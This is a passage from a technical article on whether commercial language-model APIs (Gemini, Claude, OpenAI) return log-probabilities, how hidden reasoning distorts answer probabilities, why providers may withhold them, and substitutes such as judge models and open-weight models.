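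Preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro returned log-probabilities until one day in 2026, when requests began to fail with the message that log-probabilities were "not supported for this model". One user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* guessed that the models were about to leave preview, then added that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning log-probabilities too. The Gemini 2.5 failure may have been temporary, because J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash didn't on either Vertex AI or Google's AI Studio.

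J_Kvt asked Google whether this was a bug or a decision, and whether the feature would come back. Someone, apparently on Google's staff, replied that it is "WAI" (working as intended) and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". They gave no reason and didn't mention future models, so it is unclear whether Gemini 4 will return log-probabilities.

### Anthropic

Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models through OpenAI's programming library by changing the web address, the key and the model name. In November 2026, Anthropic's page on this, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, still listed both log-probability parameters as "Ignored" and the corresponding response field as "Always empty". Anthropic refers developers to its own interface for some other missing features, such as prompt caching and summaries of the model's reasoning, but not for log-probabilities.

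A request to Claude for log-probabilities returns an empty field without an error, which can cause mistakes in a program written for OpenAI's models. If the program treats the field as an empty list and adds up the log-probabilities, the total is 0, and the sequence likelihood is exp(0) = 1. Every answer from Claude would then appear certain and pass a threshold on sequence likelihood.

Developers can still sample several answers and measure how often they agree, although the compatibility layer returns only one answer per request. Claude 4.7 and later models don't accept temperatures below 1, and the layer treats any higher value as 1. A temperature of 1 is suitable for measuring agreement, because a lower one would exaggerate it.

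### What a hidden chain of reasoning does to the answer's probability

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of everything it writes has two factors. With x for the question, r for the reasoning and y for the visible answer,

P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

If the interface hides r, the only factor it could report for the visible tokens is the second, the probability of the answer given that particular reasoning. The probability that the model gives the answer at all is an average over every chain of reasoning it might have written:

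P(y | x) = Σ_r P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

Suppose a model's reasoning arrives at 42 in 60% of runs and at 36 in the other 40%. When the model then writes its answer, it gives the number it arrived at a probability of 0.99 and the other number 0.01. The overall probability of 42 is 0.6 · 0.99 + 0.4 · 0.01, or 0.598, but the user would see 0.99 in almost every run, whether the answer was 42 or 36. That probability would reflect only that the answer follows from the reasoning. Answer-token probabilities already saturate in this way when the reasoning is visible.

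The user can estimate the 0.598 by running the model repeatedly and counting. Ten runs give a standard error of 0.155. If the interface returned the probabilities of both numbers in each run, the user could instead average the ten probabilities of 42, but this would reduce the standard error only to 0.152. (Neither method would detect an error that the model makes in every run.)

Hiding the reasoning also prevents users from computing scores that average over the whole response, and from using DeepConf, which looks for low-confidence stretches in the reasoning. A summary of the reasoning can't be scored instead, because its probability differs from that of the original text. Users also can't score the original reasoning with an open-weight model, because they don't have the text. For example, an October version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* explains that developers who use GPT-5.6 without storing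 their conversations with OpenAI get the reasoning back in encrypted form. They can return it to the model in the next request but can't read it.

The visible answer's log-probabilities may still be informative. Reasoning sometimes fails to settle the answer, and the answer's probability might then be 0.55 instead of 0.99. In experiments by Zollo and colleagues, the answer tokens alone ranked answers almost as well as the whole response, though neither ranked them very well.

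Setting effort to "none" makes log-probabilities available, but only for the answer the model gives without hidden reasoning, which may differ from its answer at high effort. A developer can ask the model to write out its working in the reply, and the interface should return log-probabilities for that working too, since it is ordinary visible text. Testing is needed to show how well log-probabilities obtained at "none" predict errors in the model's answers at higher effort.

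### Why providers withhold them

None of the three companies gives a reason in these documents. The error message for the first GPT-5 models and the reply on Google's forum each contain a rule but no explanation. The explanations that follow are conjecture.

Hidden reasoning is an obvious possible explanation for OpenAI's restriction on log-probabilities, because the rule depends on whether the model reasons. But the same rule bars developers from setting temperature and top-p, so it may be part of a wider decision to stop them from changing how reasoning models generate text. Anthropic also restricts both settings on its newer models. Technical necessity probably doesn't explain Google's restriction, since the Gemini 3 previews returned log-probabilities before the company switched them off.

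Companies may also want to make their models harder to copy. A list of 20 alternative tokens with their probabilities reveals far more about a model than the single token it outputs, and a competitor could use such lists to train an imitation. In OpenAI's guide, the two models without log-probabilities are the one described as most intelligent and one described as close to that level. OpenAI may be trying to protect its best models, but the hidden-reasoning explanation fits equally well, because both models always reason.

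The server errors on several GPT-5 models suggest a more mundane possibility, that few customers use the feature and maintaining it costs more than it brings in.

### Substitutes for models that return nothing

A second model can judge the answer. GPT-6 Astra could write an answer and GPT-6 Luna, at effort "none", could supply P(True), but the result would be Luna's confidence rather than Astra's. This pairing is also less favorable than the reverse, since Kadavath and colleagues found that models were better at judging answers from smaller models.

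OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release of an interface, built with GPT-6 Luna, for questions with a limited set of answers. It can return a choice among fixed options, a score against a rubric, or a "predicate", which *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes as an estimated probability that a condition is true. If the condition is "the proposed answer is correct", the predicate serves the same purpose as P(True). The API provides no token probabilities, so it can't replace the other three signals. A developer would need labelled answers to check whether the predicate is calibrated.

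An early customer, the document-storage company Box, uses the interface to classify business documents and sends those with lower confidence to reviewers. Box reports that on 30 insurance certificates the interface was as accurate as OpenAI's standard one and about five times as fast. Thirty cases are too few to validate a threshold for 95% accuracy under Brom's rule, even if the model got all of them right.

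### Models run on one's own machines

None of these restrictions apply to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The user can compute exact entropies and the log-probabilities of the reasoning, and can score text that the model didn't write. The user can also access the model's internal states, which the trained head in the study by Alves and Vermeersch required.

Storing the log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary at every position is impractical, however. With a vocabulary of 200,000 and four bytes per number, one position takes 0.8 megabytes and a 10,000-token response takes 8 gigabytes. Computing the entropy or self-certainty of each position during generation and keeping only the result is easier.

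The user also has to know whether the log-probabilities come from before or after the adjustments for sampling. Here are four tokens at temperature 0.5, followed by a top-p filter with a threshold of 90%, which the first token passes alone:

| Token | Before adjustment | After temperature | After temperature and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.915 | 1 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0 |
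| Third | 0.07 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0 |

The first token's log-probability is −0.36 before adjustment, −0.09 after temperature and 0 after the filter. Someone with the full list of probabilities can undo the temperature by taking the square root of each one and rescaling, but can't recover what the filter removed. After filtering, a position where the model had spread probability over several tokens would look certain. Values from before adjustment are therefore better for predicting errors. They are also easier to compare between runs with different settings, although the settings still affect which tokens the program picks.

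OpenAI's interface and vLLM typically return log-probabilities from before temperature and top-p are applied. Users can check any other program by sending it the same prompt at two temperatures and comparing the log-probabilities listed for the first token. If they match apart from small numerical differences, temperature hasn't affected them. Comparing the lists with and without a low top-p setting shows whether filtering has affected them.

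Many people instead use open-weight models through a hosting company, which decides what to return. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), a specification for a common interface across providers, includes an optional request field that sets how many of the most likely tokens to return with their log-probabilities. The field's description doesn't mention temperature or filtering, so the two-temperature check is worth running on hosted models too.
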